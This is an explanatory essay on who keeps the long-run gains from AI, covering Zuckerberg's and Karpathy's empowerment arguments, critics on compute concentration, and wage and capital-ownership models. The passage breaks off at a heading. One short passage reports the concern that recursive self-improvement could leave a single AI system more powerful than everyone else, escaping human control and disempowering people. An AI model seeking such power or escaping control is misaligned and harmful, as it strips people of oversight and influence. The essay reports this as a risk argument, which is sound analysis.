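# Who keeps the long-run gains from AI: individuals, or the most capable entities that operate it

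## The question and the two main answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) now lets one person do work that used to take a team. For example, a woman who designs wooden toys and sells them online might employ nobody and instead pay a monthly fee for several AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf. One agent answers her customers, another keeps the accounts, and others write advertisements and negotiate with timber suppliers. Ten years ago she would have hired people to do this work or, more likely, never opened the shop.

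Now suppose the agents become better than she is at deciding what to make and for whom, the part she kept for herself. A large retailer also starts to run millions of agents, as good as hers or better, which test designs and adjust prices around the clock. Her agents can now do all the work without her, and the retailer never needed her. What does she still gain?

Much of the disagreement about the long-run effects of AI is about whether individuals like her will keep what AI gives them today or the gains will pass to AI-operating entities. These are firms, states and possibly autonomous AI systems that direct AI at large scale. Economists often study the limiting case, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in their models means AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute (the computing capacity on which AI runs).

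### Four kinds of gain

AI can benefit the toy-maker through cheaper and better products, pay for her work, income from things she owns, and influence over decisions. A gain can be absolute, meaning she is better off than before, or relative, meaning she has a larger share of total income or influence than before. Each of these benefits can rise in one sense while falling in the other.

If her bookkeeping agent is worth $500 a month to her and she pays $40 for it, the $460 difference is her consumer surplus, the amount a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. National income statistics don't include it. For products, the relative question is how buyer and seller split the value. If the supplier raises the price to $400, she is still $100 a month better off than with no agent, but four fifths of the value now goes to the supplier.

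A hypothetical country produces 100 units of income a year and pays out 60 of them for work. This 60 per cent is the labour share, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. After some decades of AI, the country produces 300 units and pays out 90 for work. Workers' total pay has risen by 50 per cent, but their share of income has halved. Whether anything like this happens depends a good deal on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to labour when the relative price of the two changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, machines and labour are gross substitutes. When machines get cheaper, firms then switch to them so readily that spending on machines rises relative to spending on labour, and the labour share falls.

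She earns income from assets only if she owns some. If she has $10,000 in a fund that tracks the stock market and AI doubles the market, she gains $10,000. A founder with $10 billion in the same fund gains $10 billion, so the ratio between their holdings stays the same. She falls behind if the growth is in assets she does not own, such as AI companies that sell no shares to the public.

Influence is the exception, because its absolute and relative senses are nearly the same. It covers her vote, her ability to sue a supplier or oppose a planning application, and her freedom to buy elsewhere. With an agent's help, she can write a far better objection to the warehouse next door than she could alone. But if the developer's agents file 400 pages in reply by the next morning, her good letter may carry less weight than a clumsy one did ten years earlier. Unlike a medicine, an argument in a dispute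 becomes less effective when everyone else has equally good ones. People could therefore become richer and healthier while losing their say over what happens. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as people are replaced step by step in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power.

### The empowerment claim

The optimistic answer, called the empowerment claim, is that widely available AI gives individuals a lasting increase in their ability to get what they want and to shape events. The best-known form of this claim comes from two writers, who differ on whether the increase lasts.

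In his short 2025 essay *Power to the people*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to explain why ordinary people were the first to gain from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Powerful technologies usually reach individuals last, because early versions are scarce, expensive and hard to use. Electricity, computers and satellite navigation started with governments or the military, then spread to corporations and later to individuals. ChatGPT, by contrast, was cheap or free and answered in plain language, and it had 400 million weekly users when Karpathy wrote.

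He traced the reversal partly to what the models were good at. They performed at a nearly expert level across a very wide range of subjects, but their work was shallow and contained mistakes. An organisation already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts, so such a tool makes it somewhat better at things it could already do. An individual is an expert in one thing at most, so the same tool lets her do things she couldn't do before, such as write an app or make sense of a contract. Organisations also have to deal with old software, security rules and regulators, and an employee can lose their job over one invented fact. Habit, internal politics and bureaucracy slow organisations down too.

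Karpathy said that whether this lasts depends on how much better an AI a person can get by spending more. In 2025 spending more bought hardly any improvement, and he remarked that Bill Gates talked to the same model as everyone else. Trends such as larger models, longer computation on each question and running many copies at once widen the gap between what more and less money can buy. Distillation narrows it, since developers can train a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. Karpathy wrote that once money buys a dramatically better model, large organisations can concentrate their resources on buying intelligence, and rich families will pull further ahead of everyone else.

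His reasons for the head start depend heavily on the models being shallow and unreliable, which makes them more helpful to amateurs than to firms. Deep and reliable models would be very useful to firms. The slowness of organisations may give individuals a more lasting advantage, though a new company built around agents from the start would not have the habits that slow older ones.

On the price condition, tiers have appeared. According to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026), Meta charges as little as 20 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) for basic use of its newest model, and up to $200 a month for the premium version. A small business can still afford that. The larger gap is probably in quantity, since a big firm can pay for thousands of agents at once. Some developers have also begun to reserve certain frontier models (the most capable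 at a given time) for selected customers.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, goes further, expecting individuals to keep their advantage even after AI surpasses human ability, a stage he calls superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, he wrote that others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, with humanity living on a "dole" of its output. Meta would instead give each person their own superintelligence to pursue their own aims. He thought the rest of the decade would probably determine which path the world took. He did not say how a personal superintelligence would compete with a larger one.

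He addressed that a year later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026. Its central idea is balance of power, which he supports with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when litigants differ so much in skill and resources. One person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to secure their systems and the world would be safer than before. If only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, but if every business had it, the economy would be livelier and prosperity more widely shared.

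Each of these compares a monopoly with equality. The toy-maker's situation is between the two, because everyone has an agent but some have vastly more of them. Zuckerberg does not work through that case, but he relies on it elsewhere in the essay. He argues that criminals with AI need not overwhelm society, partly because defenders will have more compute and can therefore get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". If he is right, a law firm with a thousand times the toy-maker's compute will get more intelligence from the same model than she does, so the two will not be evenly matched in court.

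In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg bases an argument about jobs on the scarcity of compute. Compute stays finite however capable AI becomes, so any compute used to automate an existing job is unavailable for inventing something new. If inventions are worth more, he reasons, it will make more sense to use AI for those. He expects more companies with fewer people in each, including one-person studios that design custom toys, furniture or clothes. He also writes that recent statistics, which he does not name, suggest people's abilities may grow as fast as automation does.

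In *Manifesto Destiny*, a broadly sympathetic response for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier (2026) doubts that the money is going into invention. Venture funds are backing agents for one existing occupation after another, pursuing work that costs about $1.4 trillion a year in wages. Investors therefore currently see a great deal of value in this use of compute, which Zuckerberg expects to lose out. This does not refute the scarcity argument, which concerns where compute is most valuable in the long run.

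He proposes free versions for billions of people so that the technology reaches everyone. Those who want to pay for more compute would enter a "dynamic auction mechanism". He gives no rules for it, but in such an auction users typically bid for limited capacity, the price moves with demand, and the highest bidders get the capacity. He promises that everyone will get the lowest price possible and that the compute will be used for whatever people collectively find most valuable.

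He extends the balance-of-power idea to AI. Many agents, each aligned with a different person's goals, would compete with and check one another. Several laboratories whose models have different values would add another check. He fears a single system or a single owner. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk that other people raise.

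### The capture claim and a stronger one

The capture claim is that most long-run gains from AI go to the entities that operate the most capable systems. Whoever runs the best models on the most compute would get the largest part of the new income, and with it much of the influence, while the toy-maker's share of the total would shrink. Someone who holds this view can still accept Karpathy's whole account of 2025, and can accept that the toy-maker will one day have better medicine, cheaper goods and even a higher income than she has now.

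The stronger claim is that people cannot win a competition with much faster AI entities, whatever tools they own or rent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made this argument on the basis of speed. Zuckerberg concedes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could in theory leave one system with more power than everyone else combined. On this view, the eventual winner need not be a firm or a state. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made a similar argument in response to Zuckerberg's essay. He asked how Meta or anyone could control something so much smarter and faster, and described the company's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest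 AI risk*).

### Access and power

Many critics of the 2026 essay liked its aim but disputed that having access to AI means having power. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, an analyst's blog post, states the objection as "access is not power".

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, drew the distinction most precisely, in a reply that Jim Shimabukuro summarises in a round-up of reactions. Goertzel separates a balance of power among the users of a system from a balance of power over the system. If every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta sets the terms for all the users even if they are equal to one another, which he compares to "home ownership in a company town".

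In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, the legal scholar Ellen Goodman (2026) argues that power lies with the companies that own the data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Meta is building fast to catch up. Zuckerberg's answer to scarce compute is for these companies to build more, which leaves them to decide how much of it the public gets. Goodman would rather borrow from utility regulation by requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms and disclose who receives capacity and at what price, and by putting some compute under public control.

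Computing for AI is already scarce. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and by late October it had 10 million users in the United States and Canada. Meta chose to serve those two countries first, and Zuckerberg told investors that the rest of the world would have to wait because of the computing the service requires, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*.

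Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation in Oslo, points out in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) that auctions allocate by purchasing power, not need. A company training an advertising system might outbid a researcher who works on a rare disease, as Serious Insights notes, and a large law firm might run a more capable agent than the individual it faces in court. The free version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it guarantees only a minimum, and in a lawsuit the gap between the two sides is what matters. The minimum is also all that most people have, since fewer than 3 per cent of American households pay for an AI subscription, according to a figure Frazier cites.

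In the Lowy Institute's *No Mark Zuckerberg the future is not yet for everyone*, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two researchers in Singapore, compare personal AI to subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries. Zuckerberg defended that access in 2015 on the ground that everyone deserved such tools, but they write that the main beneficiary was Facebook, which expanded into new markets. They expect personal AI to have the same double effect, helping users do more while strengthening the company that supplies it. Users would gain in absolute terms but lose ground relative to the company.

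Zuckerberg had anticipated part of this. Meta's essay proposes a private mode that would hide a user's information even from Meta, and agents that would serve the user's goals instead of the company's. Meta would again release some open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because their parameters are published. Meta and like-minded companies would build enough compute to devote most of it to goals that people choose. Meta's board, not Zuckerberg alone, would approve the safety criteria for new models. He adds that it is worse for a laboratory to keep its strongest models to itself, because it then escapes every outside check.

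The open-weight models are probably the best of these answers, since a user who has downloaded one keeps it even if Meta changes its mind. Meta released one small enough for a personal computer on the day of the essay. But in October it released Muse Wonder, its attempt to match the strongest rival models, as a closed model and offered the best versions for sale directly to businesses, according to The Irish Times. A user who wants the best model therefore still has to pay for access and can't keep a copy.

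The other answers depend on Meta keeping its word. Frazier, who wants the project to succeed, recalls that Facebook once let its users vote on some site policies and later ended the votes. The business model could also conflict with the promise of an agent that serves only its user. TV Shenja's *Zuckerberg zbulon planet e Metës për inteligjencën artificiale* describes Meta's plan to keep the service free for most people and earn commissions on purchases the agents make, which would give Meta an interest in what users buy. Meta also can't guarantee that an agent will be useful on other companies' platforms. Amazon blocked Muse agents from shopping on its site shortly after the launch.

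Casey Newton, among the harsher critics, argues in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg's policy proposals match Meta's commercial interests, and that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds the technology when nobody has shown that they can control it. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors.) Even so, Newton agrees that AI will give people incredible creative tools and help them organise their lives. The absolute gain from better products is hardly in dispute here. Zuckerberg's own examples are mostly gains of this kind, such as his eight-year-old daughter writing software and making videos in an evening. But he concludes that everyone will have a greater role in shaping the world than today, which is a claim about influence that these examples do not support.

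### Where AI already outperforms its user

In late 2026, AI is much better than its typical user at mathematics and much of programming. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, recently proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem 167 years old. Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, concludes that AI no longer lacks raw intelligence but still needs knowledge of particular fields, context and practical know-how. Zuckerberg conceded something similar in October, in remarks that The Irish Times published. He said that AI could do advanced mathematics before it could handle customer support reliably, and that it still lacked the common sense of an ideal personal assistant. Both men sell AI, so their admissions about its limits deserve more trust than their forecasts. The toy-maker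 can hand over her spreadsheets with some confidence, but she should still read what the agent writes to her customers.

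## Economic models of wages when AI can do all work

Suppose the remaining limits disappear and AI can do everything the toy-maker does, including the letters to her customers. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who studies automation, works out what human work would earn in such an economy. He discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He finds that people could still work for pay, and that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in a world without AI, but that their share of total income would shrink towards zero. Some critics dispute the finding on pay, arguing that compute can't replace land and certain other things, while others dispute the finding on shares because people want some services only from other people.

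### How compute replaces human work

In Restrepo's model, people, computers or a mix of the two can do any kind of work:

amount of work done = human hours + (compute used ÷ α)

Here α (alpha) is the number of units of compute needed to replace one hour of human work. If α is 2 for bookkeeping and 50 for designing toys, then 100 units of compute replace 50 hours of bookkeeping or 2 hours of toy design.

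Restrepo assumes that α is finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines AGI, and that the economy's total compute, Q, grows without limit. Compute here includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work. A finite α can still be very high, so AGI makes it possible to automate all work, but not necessarily worthwhile. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew its patient perfectly and never got tired. Quite a few people might, and some economists expect that preference to keep human work valuable.

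Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if total output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, science and defence. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit stay finite. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

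The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the paper in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast. Benzell explains the distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work in terms of the elasticity of substitution between one kind of work and all the rest. In the standard case where that elasticity is constant, work is a bottleneck if the elasticity is 1 or below and supplementary if it is above 1.

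Suppose that moving goods is bottleneck work and that only people do it. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of transport is fixed too. As compute expands the rest of the economy, the value of one more hour of driving rises without limit. A unit of compute becomes no more valuable in its other uses, because there is more of it every year. Eventually firms move compute from those uses into driving because doing so raises output. They automate every other bottleneck for the same reason. Supplementary work may never be automated, because the value of another hour of toy-carving may level off below the cost of the compute that would replace it.

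Restrepo concludes that firms may never automate much of today's work, since they will have better uses for the compute. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as the main finding, but the model allows for it only as a possibility. If all work is bottleneck work, compute does part of every kind of job.

### Why output becomes a sum

Once compute does part of all bottleneck work, an hour of human work is interchangeable with some amount of compute. An hour the toy-maker spends on design frees 50 units of compute for use elsewhere, while an hour of her bookkeeping frees only 2, so the market pays her to design. Restrepo values each person's skill by the compute it would take to replace them in the most compute-intensive work they can do. H is the sum of these values over everyone.

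The economy then has Q + H units of resources. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Output is therefore proportional to the pooled total:

Y = A(Q + H)

where A is the output from one more unit of compute. Any supplementary work that people keep to themselves adds a further term, which is always worth less than the compute that would replace those workers.

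Before AGI, people and compute need each other, and the relationship is closer to multiplication. Suppose, for instance, that output were the square root of Q times H, with H at 100. Total wages would then rise from 50 to 150 to about 497 as Q rose from 100 to 900 to 9,900, and workers would receive half of output throughout. With a sum, extra compute adds nothing to the value of an hour's work. Here is the same growth in compute under Restrepo's formula, as an illustration with A = 1 and H = 100:

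| Compute (Q) | Output (Y) | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Nobody in this example becomes poorer in absolute terms. The owners of compute simply receive all of the growth.

Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these estimates, all the world's computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to reach the top row, where it equals 8 billion people, and further to reach the bottom row. If it doubled every year, reaching the top row would take about 16 to 23 years from the date of the estimate. These figures are only a rough guide, because brain comparisons are crude and the true α for most work is unknown. For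 the very long run, Restrepo cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations per second, at which human work would be a negligible share of the total.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response in the same conference volume, doubt that compute will keep growing at the necessary pace. Yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If hardware and algorithms both stop improving, more compute will require proportionally more spending, and some technically possible automation will never be profitable. Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, so his model can't settle whether it will. Fradkin similarly objects that we can learn little about the next hundred years from results about an infinitely distant limit. Benzell thinks it more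 than 90 per cent likely that the labour share will fall a great deal within a century of AGI, to perhaps 5 to 20 per cent, but less than 10 per cent likely that it will fall to roughly zero.

### What comparative advantage does for wages

People often object that comparative advantage keeps human work from becoming worthless. Even if AI is better than the toy-maker at everything, compute used to do her work can't be used elsewhere. The value of that other use is the opportunity cost of compute, which Zuckerberg's argument about jobs also relies on. If replacing her for an hour takes 50 units of compute and each unit would produce $1 of value elsewhere, a firm saves money by hiring her at any hourly wage below $50. Restrepo agrees, and wages in his model stay above zero for this reason.

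That $50 is also the most any employer will pay her. In the textbook model of trade, two countries specialise, and as one grows it bids up the price of what only the other makes. If England grows rich on cloth and only Portugal makes wine, wine becomes more expensive and Portugal shares in England's growth. Restrepo points out that this fails when one country is much larger than the other. A large enough England also makes its own wine, and Portugal can't charge more than English wine costs to produce. AI is like the large country. If it left some essential work to people, a fixed human workforce would hold back the whole economy. So AI does all the essential work, and its costs limit what people can charge.

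This limit also applies to supplementary work, which people keep only because it pays too little to be worth automating. If demand for hand-carved toys raised a carver's pay above the cost of the compute needed to replace her, firms would replace her.

The limit on wages is the price of compute multiplied by the amount needed to do the work, so it changes when either does. The price is holding up for now. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in 2026 that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, although better chips had appeared since. Better algorithms reduce the amount of compute needed, but the effect on wages depends on whether they do so equally for all work. If every kind of work came to need a tenth of the compute, each unit of compute would also produce ten times as much, and wages would not change. But if only toy design came to need a tenth of the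 compute, the toy-maker's maximum wage as a designer would fall by nearly nine tenths.

In another version of Restrepo's model, compute also does scientific research, and wages keep growing because new knowledge raises the output of all work, including human work. Wages grow at the growth rate of compute divided by β, a number that measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 15 per cent a year and β is 3, wages grow by 5 per cent a year and output by 20 per cent. The labour share still goes to zero, but workers get steadily richer. The conclusion that wages must stagnate applies to Restrepo's simpler version, in which technology eventually stops improving.

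### The no-AGI zone

He proves that total wages don't fall below their level before AI by considering a representative 1 per cent of the workforce who leave the AI economy and produce things as people did before AI, with no compute. Under constant returns to scale, they would produce 1 per cent of the old economy's output, all of which went to wages. Their departure would reduce the AI economy's output by exactly their current wages, because competitive markets pay workers what their work adds. It couldn't raise the combined output of the two groups, because competitive markets already arrange production to maximise the total. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as what they would produce without compute, which equals their wages before AI. Multiplying by a hundred gives the same result for the whole workforce.

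This result is about total wages, and one person's pay can still collapse. A surgeon earns a premium today because nothing else can do her work. When algorithms limit automation, she loses that premium suddenly, once the last of her tasks becomes automatable. Meanwhile, people in trades that AI can't yet do may earn a great deal for a while. When compute is the limit, firms automate gradually, workers have time to move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout.

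The proof also requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Benzell thinks this assumption is the flaw. It resembles the old idea that anyone can make a living cutting wood in the forest, but a powerful AI economy might already have used up the wood. Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem, using rare earth minerals as the example.

### When land is scarce

A fixed supply of land is enough to reverse the result. In an illustrative case, human work is still equivalent to 100 units of compute, and output is Y = (Q + 100)^0.8, where Q is the amount of compute. Landowners receive 20 per cent of output. Because the amount of land is fixed, doubling compute and labour together raises output by only 74 per cent.

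| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Income from land | Income from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 39.8 | 31.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| 900 | 251.2 | 20.1 | 50.2 | 180.9 |
| 9,900 | 1,584.9 | 12.7 | 317.0 | 1,255.2 |

Total wages fall by 60 per cent while output grows fortyfold. Compute and people now compete for land, so each worker has less land to work with as compute grows.

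The no-AGI zone doesn't help workers, because they need land there too. Suppose Q is 900, and 1 per cent of workers move to the zone and rent 1 per cent of the land. They would produce about 0.40 but owe 0.50 in rent. They could cover the rent by using less land, but then they would earn the same as they do outside the zone.

Restrepo acknowledges this and gives two replies. First, AI may help expand the supply of land, energy and other limiting factors. Second, even if it doesn't, his proof still holds for the sum of wages and land income, which rises from 39.8 to 329.7 in the table. He reasons that people own land just as they own their labour, so they can't be worse off collectively.

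People can gain collectively while those who own no land become poorer. If everyone owned an equal plot, each person's income apart from compute would be about eight times as high in the last row as in the first. A tenant who owns nothing would lose 60 per cent of her pay while the rent on any given plot rose fortyfold, so her wage, though still positive, might not be enough to live on.

How much wages fall depends on the share of output that goes to owners of the scarce resource. If landowners received 2 per cent of output instead of 20, the same growth in compute would cut wages by about 9 per cent, and modest technical progress could make up for that. As a rough guide to the current share, mining is 1.2 per cent of US output, according to the economist Philip Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026). That figure leaves out building land and farmland, and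 nobody knows what a compute-heavy economy would run short of.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo compares full automation with none. Today's workers are in between. They already use many machines, which make their work more valuable, so they have more to lose than workers who start with no machines.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which AI automates tasks in order of the compute they require, starting with the least. Each advance raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by pushing workers into the remaining tasks. Investment raises wages because adding machines makes workers scarcer by comparison. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

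They simulate four cases, all starting with a labour share of 66 per cent.

| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Takes over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, never all | Rise forever, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
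| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages collapse in the baseline AGI case, even though output then grows by 18 per cent a year. They collapse before AI can do everything because, once most tasks are automated, workers crowd into the few that are left, until one more worker is worth no more than one more unit of capital. Workers fare better in the bout-of-automation case because AI still can't do some tasks, and after nine years there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

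This result is compatible with Restrepo's finding that total wages stay at or above their old level. Restrepo's proof guarantees that wages won't fall below what workers would earn with no machines at all, which still allows a large fall from the current wage. With the parameters that Korinek and Suh list, the wage works out at about 1.4 at the start and 0.5 after the collapse, a loss of nearly two thirds. In their equations, 0.5 is also what workers would earn with no machines, so the wage falls to the minimum that Restrepo's proof allows.

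Korinek and Suh then add a fixed resource, such as minerals, which receives 10 per cent of output. Wages in the business-as-usual case, which rose forever without this resource, now peak after about ten years. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do. Automating research, by contrast, raises wages along with all other incomes, as in Restrepo's version. Slowing automation would also benefit workers, but a growing share of output would be lost.

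Autor and Kausik (2026) give a more hopeful estimate for the nearer future. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, they show that under competition and constant returns, wages peak at a certain labour share. When the labour share is above that level, more automation raises wages even as it lowers the share. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above it, and that the falling labour share accounts for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This agrees with the early part of Korinek and Suh's path, where wages are still rising, but it doesn't show how close the peak is.

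### Paying for work because a person does it

The models so far assume that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. Thompson and colleagues find this implausible for sport, since people watch athletes for the human struggle. Benzell mentions a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of a priestly family. Fradkin replied that he could easily imagine a virtual priest. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs." They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

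In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who now also directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, says he thinks there could still be enough jobs for people. He starts with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the rest of their money on other things. If AI makes most products cheap, he expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer pays for. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers as well as artists, and counts nearly 50 million American jobs in such sectors.

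He supports this with experiments. In one, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. In another, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a print by 44 per cent if a person had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had. (In the interview with Patel, Imas said that being unique made no difference for the AI prints, which doesn't match the essay.)

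The experiments show that AI involvement weakens one kind of appeal, exclusivity, in one kind of product. Exclusivity by its nature can't support everyone's earnings, and a nurse's pay doesn't depend on it. It would be more useful to know how much extra people will pay for a human doctor or tutor when a machine is just as good, but Imas says nobody has collected that data. Buyers may pay extra for a toy that the toy-maker carved herself, but the results suggest they would probably pay less if they learned that her AI agents designed it.

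Trammell gives the best case for human work in his Forethought essay before rejecting it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, which looks hopeless for workers. Now hold L at 1 and let K grow. When K is 1, spending on human services works out at 9 per cent of the total. At 5 it is 52 per cent, and at 10 it is 99 per cent. The consumer already has all the machine-made goods she could want, their price falls to almost nothing, and she spends her money on the only thing that is still scarce.

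But he doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because companies keep inventing new things to buy. He told Patel to imagine a Mongolian economist of 1400 who knew only horses, yurts and yogurt. That economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough of all three and spend their fortunes on singers. Instead, people bought cars and telephones, and the share spent on singers stayed tiny. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of US output today, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent.

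Some machine-made goods also remain valuable however abundant they become, because buyers need more of them than their opponents have. Trammell lists weapons, hacking and legal services as examples. Human services also take up the customer's time. An evening spent at a mediocre concert can't be spent on something better, and people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't switch to a human driver even if the ride were free.

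Imas replies that he claims only that the labour share won't fall to zero, though it may well fall. His evidence is that the rich spend heavily on handmade clothes, personal service and the attention of other people. Trammell answers in the comments that this compares rich and poor people at a single time, when both can buy the same inventions. The rich have spent more on human services since the Dark Ages, and society has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero. This seems right as a criticism of Imas's inference, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because performers are a narrow group and people have spent a growing part of their income on teachers and nurses. But teachers and nurses are paid largely for work that no machine could do, and no one knows how much of their pay would remain once machines could do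 that work.

Even a high labour share might not help most people. Trammell notes that it could go to a few star entertainers while everyone else's wages shrank relative to the economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in how easily AI can replace them, an ever smaller group of superstars earns ever more.

### Politics outside the models

All of these models assume that markets are competitive and that workers are paid what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues doubt that these assumptions would hold under the inequality the models predict. The shareholders of AI companies could become powerful enough to change how income is distributed, and workers might then receive less than their work adds. Restrepo's no-AGI zone also depends on politics, because people would have to be allowed to keep the territory.

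Wage calculations cannot settle who keeps the long-run gains from AI, because they take property rights and the rules of payment as assumptions. Wages also don't measure people's influence or the consumer surplus they get from free products. Imas said of his own and Trammell's work that "we don't have any political economy in any of our models". In Restrepo's model, total wages stay at 100 while output reaches 10,000, but this result rests on the assumption that the owners of the other 9,900 keep respecting the contracts of people whose work they could do without.

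## Economic models of who owns the AI capital

If the owners do respect those contracts, the toy-maker keeps her wage, but her share of all other income depends on what she owns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the fullest account of how ownership might develop in such an economy. It builds on the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn more on their savings. In his account, only heavy redistribution or shocks, such as wars and spendthrift heirs, interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that wealth probably will concentrate this way in the future.

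### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

A carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer and less from a third, because she has only two hands. Similarly, as owners accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less and each worker earns more, because labor becomes the scarce input. If owners double their capital and the return on it falls from 10 per cent to 4, their total income drops by a fifth. Trammell and Patel compare them to oasis owners who dig new wells until the desert is a swamp, and who then earn less from selling far more water.

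In the past, when the rich saved more, the return on their capital fell, which offset part of their gain, and other people's pay rose. This happens when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, as most of the evidence suggests it is. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between 20 and 40 per cent for most of the time on record.

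Once machines can do all the work that people do, a new robot can be productive without a human worker. Robots can build, run and repair other robots, so the return on them does not fall as their number grows, and the share of income that goes to their owners rises towards 100 per cent.

Very few people own much of this kind of capital. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own, the next 9 per cent hold 39 per cent, and the bottom half holds 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. About half of the poorer half's wealth is housing, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy. A cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots, and the very rich won't want it. The median American house costs as much as over 400 acres of pasture in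 Montana, so most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For American incomes it is 0.42 before redistribution. If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, it would settle at a high level after full automation, perhaps 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

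### How a gap in returns compounds

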